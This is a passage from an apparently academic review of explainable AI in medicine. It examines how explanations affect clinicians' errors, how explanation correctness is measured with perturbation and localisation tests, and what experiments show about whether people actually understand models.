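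Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". That may be too harsh, because the unaided participants were already reluctant to say yes. Their threshold was about 1.16 on a scale where zero is neutral and higher values mean more reluctance, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is, as with the threshold for a sepsis alert.

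All three experiments used laypeople, who made judgements about houses, incomes and words, whereas Miller designed evaluative AI for experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a clinical tool that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses, and Sporsem and colleagues used Miller's framework to interpret 18 months of work with hospital clinicians. But the claim that evaluative AI improves clinicians' knowledge is still extrapolated from the experiments with laypeople.

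### Errors in agreement and in conflict

A clinician can see whether she and the software agree, but not which of them is right. In his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) defines three kinds of error by whether the two agree and which is right. The definitions in the table are his, and the effects of explanations are inferences from them.

| Error | What happens | How an explanation could prevent it | How an explanation could cause it |
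|---|---|---|---|
| **True conflict** | The clinician is wrong and does not heed correct AI advice. | It points out a sign she has overlooked. | It highlights something irrelevant, so she rejects advice she would otherwise have taken. |
| **False conflict** | The clinician is right, but incorrect AI advice persuades her to adopt a wrong diagnosis. | It reveals that the output depends on a scanner label. | It offers a convincing medical reason for the wrong diagnosis. |
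| **False confirmation** | The clinician is wrong, and an equally wrong AI confirms her diagnosis. | It reveals that the AI reached the same diagnosis for a bad reason. | It adds reasons that seem to support her, so she stops looking. |

False confirmation is the hardest of these to prevent with an explanation, because clinicians have little reason to study an explanation when the software agrees with them. The definitions fit yes-or-no diagnoses best. If the dermatologist suspects basal cell carcinoma, the software suggests actinic keratosis and the man has melanoma, both diagnoses are wrong, but the software has not confirmed the dermatologist's.

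Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children while describing their reasoning aloud. The physicians first decided alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing an explanation. Across 330 diagnoses, the AI slightly improved overall performance, but false conflict and false confirmation together accounted for most of the errors. The physicians trusted the AI more when it came with explanations. When it confirmed a wrong diagnosis, they seemed to trust it blindly with or without an explanation.

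According to Rosenbacke, over two-thirds of all errors occurred when the AI confirmed the physician's judgement. He uses this to criticise a proposal to use AI as a second opinion, under which physicians need do nothing further when it agrees with them. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean that the AI caused these errors, because the physicians were wrong before they saw its output. To show that it did, one would need evidence that without its agreement they would have ordered another test or consulted a colleague. The physicians also always saw the explanation last, so their greater trust in it may partly reflect having spent longer on the case.

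False conflict is easier to attribute to the AI, because the clinician had the right diagnosis and gave it up. Rosenbacke and two co-authors found many such errors when they reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians. These errors offset most of the clinicians' gains from accepting correct advice, and the problem was worse among the most experienced. An average would have shown only a small net gain, hiding both effects. Researchers could use Rosenbacke's classification to count the errors an explanation removes and adds, though it doesn't prescribe any particular explanation.

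### Two-factor retrieval

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) propose that clinicians check an AI's diagnosis against X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The AI names a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it). The software then shows four other X-rays on which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The clinician compares them with her patient's X-ray and makes her own diagnosis. The two factors are the software retrieving suitable images and the clinician recognizing a match.

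Unlike the search for similar cases described earlier, this method selects images only by their diagnosis, so they need not otherwise resemble the patient's X-ray. The images don't show what led the AI to its output, so they can't be tested for accuracy as explanations of it. They are meant to remind the clinician what the disease looks like, so that she can accept a right answer and notice a wrong one. However, they illustrate only the AI's diagnosis. A physician who wonders whether the shadow is fluid would have to recall what fluid looks like.

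Solomon and colleagues tested the method with 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four formats, by choosing from a list of 14 options. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about two-thirds of them. The table gives the physicians' accuracy.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
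| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and two-factor retrieval | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe roughly 70% as the highest overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Across all cases, weighted by how often the AI was right, accuracy was about 55% with two-factor retrieval, 52% with the AI diagnosis alone and 38% with no AI. When the AI was right, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 57% to 81% with retrieval and 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There was also no complementarity, because the AI working by itself correctly diagnosed about 67% of the images, more than people did with its help.

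The results give even less support to the idea that the pictures help physicians notice a wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time both with and without the pictures. Solomon and colleagues think that physicians rely on their own expertise in these cases. But the images were difficult, and physicians without AI were right about only 24% of them, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

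Two-factor retrieval looked more useful when physicians had little confidence in their answers. With it, they were right about 30% of the time, compared with 15% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 10% when they saw a heatmap. These figures come from a fraction of the 207 answers in each format, and a hospital could not rely on them unless someone repeated the experiment. Nobody asked the physicians whether they had learned to recognise a disease better, so the experiment tested only their decisions.

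### Cognitive forcing and frictional AI

All the designs so far assume that clinicians will study what the software shows them. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think at the moment of decision. Medicine used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative this way before AI did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in three ways. Participants had to request the advice, commit to an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The explanation stayed the same, but it was supposed to help more because people would read it with a question or an answer of their own in mind.

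In the experiment, 199 laypeople looked at pictures of meals, and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with their estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people who were shown its advice and explanation immediately were able to find the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing and 49% for people without any AI. Cognitive forcing also reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%.

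Across all the meals, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. Losses when the advice was right must therefore have largely offset any gains from forcing when the advice was wrong. Forcing could still be worthwhile in medicine if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring right advice, but it did not improve people's judgement in general.

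Forcing also made the designs less acceptable to participants, who found them more complex. When the AI was wrong, participants generally did worse with the designs they trusted and liked more. Miller informally polled the audience of a talk, asking them to choose between two imaginary friends, one who gives an opinion with reasons and one who only comments on your own ideas. All but three of more than 100 people preferred the second. The participants' ratings are a reason to be cautious about this poll, because people may like the thought of such a friend more than the work that comes with one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped most among people who enjoy mental effort. The others got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

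Le and colleagues tested a stricter form of forcing, in which participants saw the evidence for the AI's answer but not the answer. Overreliance fell to 54%, about the same as under evaluative AI, but underreliance rose to 41%. Many participants ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's may make clinicians more likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke found that some physicians already clung to their initial wrong diagnosis. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Requiring a judgement first might therefore reduce false conflict errors but increase true conflict errors.

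The order also matters for the AI if it is a language model that can read the clinician's opinion. The prompt in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tells the model to ask an inexperienced clinician for the case details, and then whether she wants to share her own assessment before it begins its analysis. A clinician who accepts has had to form a view, which is the purpose of forcing. But the AI's opinion is then no longer independent of hers, so its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right.

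Frictional AI is a broader term for designs that deliberately make a decision harder to encourage reflection. Fregosi and colleagues propose a "judicial" version, in which the clinician must decide between two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. The diagnoses can come from a single system or from two systems that each justify their own. The justifications are meant to show the clinician the case for each diagnosis. Unlike evaluative AI, this design does not let her choose which hypotheses to explore, so she could easily miss a third diagnosis.

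Fregosi and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation, then five with a judicial protocol that presents two diagnoses. They were still collecting data and reported no results, so any contribution to clinicians' knowledge is still assumed. The AI's advice is simulated and the justifications are written to persuade, so the experiment cannot test whether the AI's explanations are correct. Besides accuracy and confidence, it measures the sense of agency, meaning how far participants feel that the system influenced them, that the decision was their own and that they are responsible for it. It is reasonable to care about these feelings because clinicians have to answer for their decisions, but a clinician could feel fully responsible for a diagnosis that neither side had given her good reason to believe. The single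 recommendation always comes first, so a better result with two diagnoses might only reflect practice.

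## What can be measured without human participants

Researchers who evaluate explanations without participants mostly measure correctness, in two main ways. With perturbation measures, they alter the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and record how much the model's output changes. With localisation measures, they check how much the explanation overlaps with a region they already know to be relevant.

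Suppose the emergency physician's next patient does have pneumonia, in the lower left lung. As before, the portable scanner has left its label in the corner of the X-ray, the model returns 91%, and most of that score comes from the label. Two explanation methods each produce a heatmap, one mainly highlighting the label and the other mainly highlighting the infected lung. To keep the arithmetic short, the image has only three patches: the label, the infected lung and the heart.

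| | Label heatmap | Lung heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of colour on label, lung and heart | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 70%, 20% |
| Output after each deletion | 41%, 31%, 12% | 86%, 82%, 12% |
| Average (lower is better) | 28% | 60% |
| Output after each insertion | 82%, 88%, 91% | 33%, 41%, 91% |
| Average (higher is better) | 87% | 55% |
| Strongest colour inside the infected lung | No | Yes |
| Share of colour inside the infected lung | 30% | 70% |

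### Perturbation measures

In a deletion test, software blanks out the patches one at a time, starting with the most strongly coloured, and records the output after each step. The output drops from 91% to 41% when the software follows the label heatmap and blanks out the label first, but barely changes when it follows the lung heatmap and blanks out the lung first. A low average output means the output fell early, so the label heatmap does better. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the patches in the same order. Restoring the label alone raises the output to 82%, and the label heatmap does better again.

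These tests can mislead because the network was not trained on X-rays with a black rectangle in place of a lung. Its output might change because the image is unusual, even if the lung played no part in the original score. Researchers can fill the gap with a blur or an average grey instead, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of filling strongly affects which explanation methods score best.

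Retraining avoids testing a network on altered images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, train a new network on what remains, and check whether it loses more accuracy than one trained on images with random pixels removed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it requires a lot of computation. It shows whether the removed pixels held useful information, but the original network may not have used that information.

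Sarpong and Commey also describe a check that changes the model instead of the image. Researchers replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers. If the heatmap stays much the same, it can't have been describing what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation, a well-known method, fails this check. A method that passes could still be wrong in other ways.

### Localisation measures

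Localisation measures need a reference region, such as a radiologist's outline of the infected lung. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its most strongly coloured point lies inside the outline, and a miss otherwise. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's colour that lies inside the outline. The lung heatmap does better on both measures, with a hit and 70%, compared with a miss and 30% for the other heatmap.

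The lung heatmap is the less correct of the two, because the label produced most of the score. Localisation measures correctness only if the model relies on the region inside the outline. Otherwise it measures whether the explanation shows what a radiologist expects to see, which is closer to plausibility.

For this reason, researchers often use artificial data in which they plant the only feature that distinguishes the classes. A model that classifies such data accurately should be using that feature, although Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

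### Why the measures disagree

The two families can give conflicting results even when nobody has made a mistake, because a model may use evidence outside the region that experts consider relevant. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found such a conflict with brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, then trained a second version to also produce heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped.

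The second version's heatmaps matched the tumours better. The strongest colour fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%, and relevance mass rose from 11% to 18%. The perturbation results were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The insertion and deletion changes were no larger than the typical variation between the five splits of the data. The extra training also changed the network, so the two sets of heatmaps explain different models. Still, anyone who looked only at the localisation scores would have reported that the explanations had clearly improved.

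The pituitary tumours in this study best illustrate the problem. Both versions classified more than 94% of them correctly, yet the strongest colour fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had shown that a model can tell the tumour types in this collection apart without using the tumour, partly from the anatomy in the slice chosen to represent each patient. The heatmaps may therefore have missed the tumour because the network did not use it, or they may have been poor heatmaps. The localisation score cannot distinguish these possibilities.

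The disagreement persists with artificial data. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated noisy curves and planted a pattern at a random position in each. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. The localisation score measured how well an explanation picked out the planted pattern. The perturbation score compared deleting the highest-ranked points first with deleting the lowest-ranked points first.

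Explanations for the class with the stronger or longer pattern scored better on localisation in seven of eight datasets, while those for the other class scored better on perturbation in six of eight. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores may disagree because a network needs only part of a pattern, such as its start. A correct explanation would then highlight that part and miss most of the region that counts as the right answer.

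Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers that reduces this uncertainty. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. With X-rays, they could add a visible label to most of the pneumonia images and confirm that removing it changes the model's output. They would then know one region that the model uses and could check the explanation against it. This test would not show whether the same explanation method can find subtler dependencies, such as one on lung texture.

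### The disagreement problem

When explanation methods disagree about the same output, users have no obvious way to choose between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed six ways to measure this disagreement. Suppose one method lists the main contributors to a sepsis score, in order, as the culture order, the pulse and the white cell count, while another lists the culture order, the temperature and the pulse. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only the culture order has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33. Stricter versions also require both methods to agree on whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

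Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and everyday photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, rank correlation ranged from 0.001 for two methods that scored individual pixels to 0.90 for LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored the same large patches. None of the data was medical, but clinical software uses several of the same methods.

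Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often come across conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A clinician who saw two conflicting heatmaps would usually have less technical knowledge to help them choose.

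Much of the disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey give a small example, a model with a single input x and the output

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

Suppose x is the level of a blood marker, on a scale where this patient is at 1. The output rises steeply at first and then levels off, so at 1 it is 0.993 and almost flat. A method based on the local slope measures how much the output would change if the marker changed slightly. The slope at 1 is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so this method gives the marker almost no importance. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope from a baseline of 0 to the patient's level of 1, which measures how much of the output is due to the marker being at 1 instead of 0. It attributes 0.993, the entire output, to the marker.

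Both numbers are correct, but a doctor needs the larger one to understand why the risk is high and the smaller one to judge whether a slightly lower reading would have mattered. Software could mislead doctors by displaying either number under the heading "importance".

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods with different assumptions reflects those assumptions rather than the model. This is too generous to methods that fail even the check with random parameters. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that agreement between methods doesn't prove they are correct. LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the input, so if a network reacts oddly to gaps in an image, they could easily make the same mistake.

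### The value of an explanation for a decision

A hospital also needs to know whether a correct explanation would be of any use. Whether greater correctness improves understanding is a question for experiments with people, but *Explanations are a Means to an End* shows how to calculate beforehand how much an explanation could improve decisions. It starts from an ideal user, who knows how the available information relates to the true diagnosis and always takes the best action. The ideal user's expected score with information V is

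R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

Here, s is the true state of the patient, a is the action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action in that state. Given information v, the ideal user picks the action with the highest expected score, and R(V) is the average of these expected scores over the possible values of v. The table shows the three kinds of value the framework defines, and how much of the potential value a particular explanation could supply by itself.

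| Quantity | Formula | What it takes to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(X) − R(∅) | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Potential value to a human | R(X) − R(H) | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
| Part that the explanation supplies by itself | R(H, Z) − R(H) | The same, plus the explanations |
| Behavioural value | B(with Z) − B(without Z) | An experiment in which people use the explanation |

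X is everything the user can see about the case, such as the X-ray, and ∅ means knowing only how common the disease is. H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, Z for the explanation, and B for people's actual average score. R(H) is the score an ideal user could achieve by knowing people's decisions, so it can be higher than people's own score. If a clinician were wrong in 70% of yes-or-no cases, an ideal user would reverse her decisions and be right in 70%.

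The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation at all. Software computes a heatmap from the X-ray x and the model's output ŷ, so anyone who knows both could in principle work out the heatmap z. Seeing it therefore leaves the probability of disease unchanged:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The best action is also the same, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). If the user can see all of the model's inputs, even the model's output adds nothing, and R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). In the emergency department, the scanner label is visible on the X-ray. An ideal physician would already know how often patients with such labels have pneumonia and what the rest of the image indicates, so she would not need the heatmap or the model's 91%.

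Real physicians are not like this, and the framework describes two ways an explanation could help them. Some users take in the information imperfectly. For example, a physician may never have noticed the label, and a heatmap can draw her attention to it. Others have the relevant beliefs but fail to turn them into the best decision, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help them judge whether the AI's answer is likely to be right. In both cases, the explanation helps them use information that was already available to them.

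A user who knows nothing about how the explanation relates to right and wrong answers cannot benefit from it, unless it directly gives the probability that the AI is right. The argument also applies only when the user has seen all the model's inputs, so it does not cover a doctor whose sepsis alert was based on a blood result she hadn't seen yet.

### Estimates from real data

*Explanations are a Means to an End* examines the decision whether to order a biopsy, using chest X-rays from a public archive. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score an ideal user would get without looking at the X-rays, so better use of the images could noticeably improve these decisions. Explanations that showed similar cases carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but all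 carried much less than the X-rays.

The potential value to a human was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost no information beyond how common the disease was. But a set of rules, not a physician, had derived these decisions from radiology reports, so the result probably reflects the rules more than the skill of radiologists. The 0.12 is also approximate, because the calculation groups similar images and treats each group as a single piece of information. Without this grouping, an ideal user could memorise the diagnosis for each X-ray, since every X-ray is unique.

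The framework also helps to interpret two existing experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing participants similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

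In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Their decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. Researchers could have used the framework to predict this result before the experiment, but no one has yet shown that it can predict results that aren't already known.

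The hotel experiment also included heatmaps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), and the interval overlaps with the one for the real heatmaps. Random highlights contain no information about what influenced the model's output, so most of the real heatmaps' benefit may have had little to do with their correctness. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

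If the potential value is a good guide, designers should be able to use it to build better explanations. An online experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports this. The experiment paired a SHAP explanation with a second one that highlighted information participants' own decisions tended to miss. Participants improved more with both explanations than with SHAP alone or no explanation.

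### An invented example with 100 diagnoses

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80. Its explanations are fully correct, and some of them show that the output depended on an artefact such as a scanner label. The hospital checks past cases and finds this pattern:

| | Explanation shows an artefact | Explanation shows none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 5 | 75 | 80 |
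| AI wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Without explanations, the clinicians follow the AI and get 80 right. An ideal user who sees only the AI's answers and the explanations would notice that 15 of the 20 answers with an artefact are wrong. She would reverse all 20, correcting 15 errors and introducing 5, and get 90 right. In the notation above, R(H) is 0.80 and R(H, Z) is 0.90, so the explanations could add 10 correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

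A real user reverses 6 of the 15 wrong answers and 2 of the 5 right ones, and gets 80 + 6 − 2 = 84, a behavioural value of 4 per 100. She acts on 40% of the artefacts and gets 40% of the possible benefit, so she loses the rest by ignoring artefacts too often. Training her to take them more seriously might help more than a better heatmap would.

Now suppose that artefacts are as common among right answers as among wrong ones, appearing in 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. This could happen if the label usually points to the right diagnosis because most patients on that ward do have pneumonia. The explanations are as correct as before and would score equally well on a sound test of correctness. But answers with an artefact are now wrong 20% of the time, the same as the rest, so the ideal user ignores the artefacts and gets 80 right, no more than without the explanation. A real user who still reversed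 40% of the answers with artefacts would get only about 75 right, fewer than without the explanation.

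## Experiments on whether people understand the model

Baer and colleagues tested how correct an explanation must be for people to learn from it, using forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. They say no earlier experiment had varied correctness in controlled steps. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and designed a task where background knowledge would not help.

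### Four levels of correctness

Participants saw curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random. The team had added a peak or a valley 30 points long to each curve. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The random movement also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap showed them where it was, but they still had to look at the curve there and work out that a peak meant Class A.

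The team made heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted region left or right. At 70% correctness, for example, the region covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered and 9 neighbouring points that didn't. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same at every level. Each participant saw only one level, practised on 20 curves with feedback about the AI's answers, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

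| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The 85% group was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the 100% group, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Baer and colleagues had chosen 10 points, or two more errors in 20 curves, as the drop that would matter. The comparison is inconclusive because the interval includes both larger drops than that and no drop at all. Scores in the 100% group varied more than the team had expected when it chose the sample size, which made the estimate less precise.

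Participants were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and about equally accurate at 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which hardly anyone can learn the rule. If they are right, improving an explanation from 55% to 70% would not help its readers. But the 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall. The first two drops in accuracy were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stopped at the level of guessing would have produced much the same averages.

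The individual scores fit a threshold somewhat better. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, a score someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. So incorrect heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all.

A shifted heatmap may have hidden the rule by cutting the peak or valley in half. The right half of a peak and the left half of a valley both slope downwards, so people in the 55% group could have seen much the same highlighted slope for both classes.

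### Why correct heatmaps often failed

More than half of the 100% group scored below 80%, although their heatmaps marked the right place every time. Baer and colleagues can't say why. One likely reason is that a heatmap marks a place, and readers have to work out which feature there matters. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the colours, not the curve underneath, when asked what the AI used. The same could happen with an X-ray, where a heatmap over the lower left lung doesn't show whether the model responded to a shadow, an edge or the overall brightness.

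Some participants may also have paid little attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The team hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that they had hidden it too well. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

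Their timing data are more informative. Participants spent a little over half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This supports the suspicion that explanations rarely prevent false confirmation, in which the clinician is wrong and the AI agrees.

People who predicted the AI accurately did not always know what it was doing. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the right rule, which was that the AI looked for a local peak or valley. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine described a wrong rule and two described none. They may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Or they may have learned to match the highlighted shape to a letter without realising why it worked. These people could predict the system but could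 not explain it, which are two of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes clinical explanations difficult. Participants were laypeople, about a third of whom reported a technical background, and the AI was simulated. It followed its rule perfectly and was always right, so a heatmap that correctly showed what the AI relied on also highlighted the right part of the curve. In the emergency department, by contrast, the correct heatmap highlighted a scanner label with no medical meaning. The experiment cannot show whether people would recognise such a shortcut. A physician's knowledge of lungs might help her recognise it, but might also make an incorrect heatmap more convincing.

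Baer and colleagues tested only heatmaps over curves, with only one kind of error. Every participant saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the 70% heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. The overlap levels also can't be converted into the scores developers report, because 70% overlap with a planted feature is not the same as a score of 0.7 on a deletion test.

### Earlier experiments on correctness

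Earlier experiments, which Baer and colleagues review, seemed to contradict one another. Some found clear harm from incorrect explanations. When Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify birds with an AI's help, incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found something similar with logic puzzles.

Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations in a task on architectural styles. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked without it. If the same is true in medicine, a trainee who learns a false sign of pneumonia from an explanation could keep using it on X-rays the software never analyses.

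Colin and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between correctness scores and understanding. Their participants studied heatmaps from several explanation methods and then predicted a model's outputs for new images. On some sets of images, participants made worse predictions with the methods that had better scores. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) also found no relationship between computed scores and how well people and an AI classified images together.

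These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Morrison, Cabitza, Spitzer and their colleagues compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Colin, Nguyen and their colleagues compared existing methods, whose scores often differed only slightly and whose heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues could not determine the effect of a 15-point difference, even with about 100 people and heatmaps that were otherwise alike. A comparison of existing methods could therefore easily miss an effect. People can also classify many photographs by eye, however poor the heatmap is.

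However, the studies that found harm measured how often people were right about the bird, puzzle or building, not whether they understood the model. Participants may have followed the AI less because its explanations looked foolish, not because they misunderstood how it worked.

### The illusion of understanding

Asking people whether they understand a model is much quicker than testing them, but their answers are unreliable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises two studies of the problem. Rozenblit and Keil found that people feel they know how bicycles and zips work, but their confidence drops sharply when they are asked to explain them in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with AI. Users felt they understood a model after seeing explanations, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

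In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people who saw fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was 40% among people whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% among those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, although nearly everyone in those two groups was close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated with participants' accuracy only in the 100% group, at 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question, and most of the correlations in the other groups were near zero. Within the 100% group, ratings were unrelated to accuracy among the 28 people who scored below 80%. These results are exploratory and come from small groups. If they hold up, self-ratings are informative only when the explanations are known to be correct, which clinicians usually can't know.

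People can also give higher ratings to the explanation they understand less well. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants found a transparent explanation easier to understand than one based on Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, but they scored better on tests of understanding with the Shapley explanation. Participants given explanations also felt better able to act on the AI's output than those given none, but the two groups did about equally well when tested on this.

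The results for counterfactuals are similar. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently report better understanding after seeing one, but only some studies that tested their understanding found an improvement. In the paper's own experiment, counterfactuals that gave a single changed value had no significant effect on tested understanding, while those that gave a range of values did better. A range may be more useful because it shows how far a value can move before the output changes.

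In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of AI visualisations and their trust higher when a language model explained the visualisations. Because these were self-ratings, participants may have understood more or only felt that they did.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also read an explanation correctly and then infer too much from it. Suppose a sepsis model lists "temperature 35.4°C: +6 points" for a patient. A doctor may conclude that a higher temperature would lower the score. A small increase might, but fever is also a sign of sepsis, so a larger increase could raise the score again. The list shows only what the current temperature contributed.

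*Explanation Navigator* describes interviews with nine laypeople about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of the same applicant's score: a list of feature contributions, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed. The interviewers asked four questions about each explanation, some of which could not be answered from it.

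Participants mostly read the displayed information correctly. When the display didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its curve, although steepness shows how much changing the feature would change the prediction, not how much its current value contributed. Seven assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants took apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

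A larger experiment with 316 people measured how common such mistakes were. Participants studied either the list of contributions or the curves, then answered ten questions about new applicants. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only seen the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions with the list and 16.4% with the curves. With the list, they got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, so a study that asked only those would have missed most of the problem.

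Two other groups practised with a chat system before the test. For one group, the system pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and gave the reason. This raised recognition to 49.7% with the list and 34.3% with the curves. For the other group, the system also supplied a second explanation that answered the question, and recognition rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. Participants could not use the system during the test, so they had learned something about the explanations themselves. They also did better on the answerable questions than people without guidance, so they were not just choosing "cannot tell" more often.

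Guidance did not significantly change how easy people said the explanations were to understand. People who failed to recognise most of the unanswerable questions found the explanations about as easy to understand as people who recognised most of them. Clearer explanations may even make such mistakes more likely. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation and found that people were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the types they understood best.

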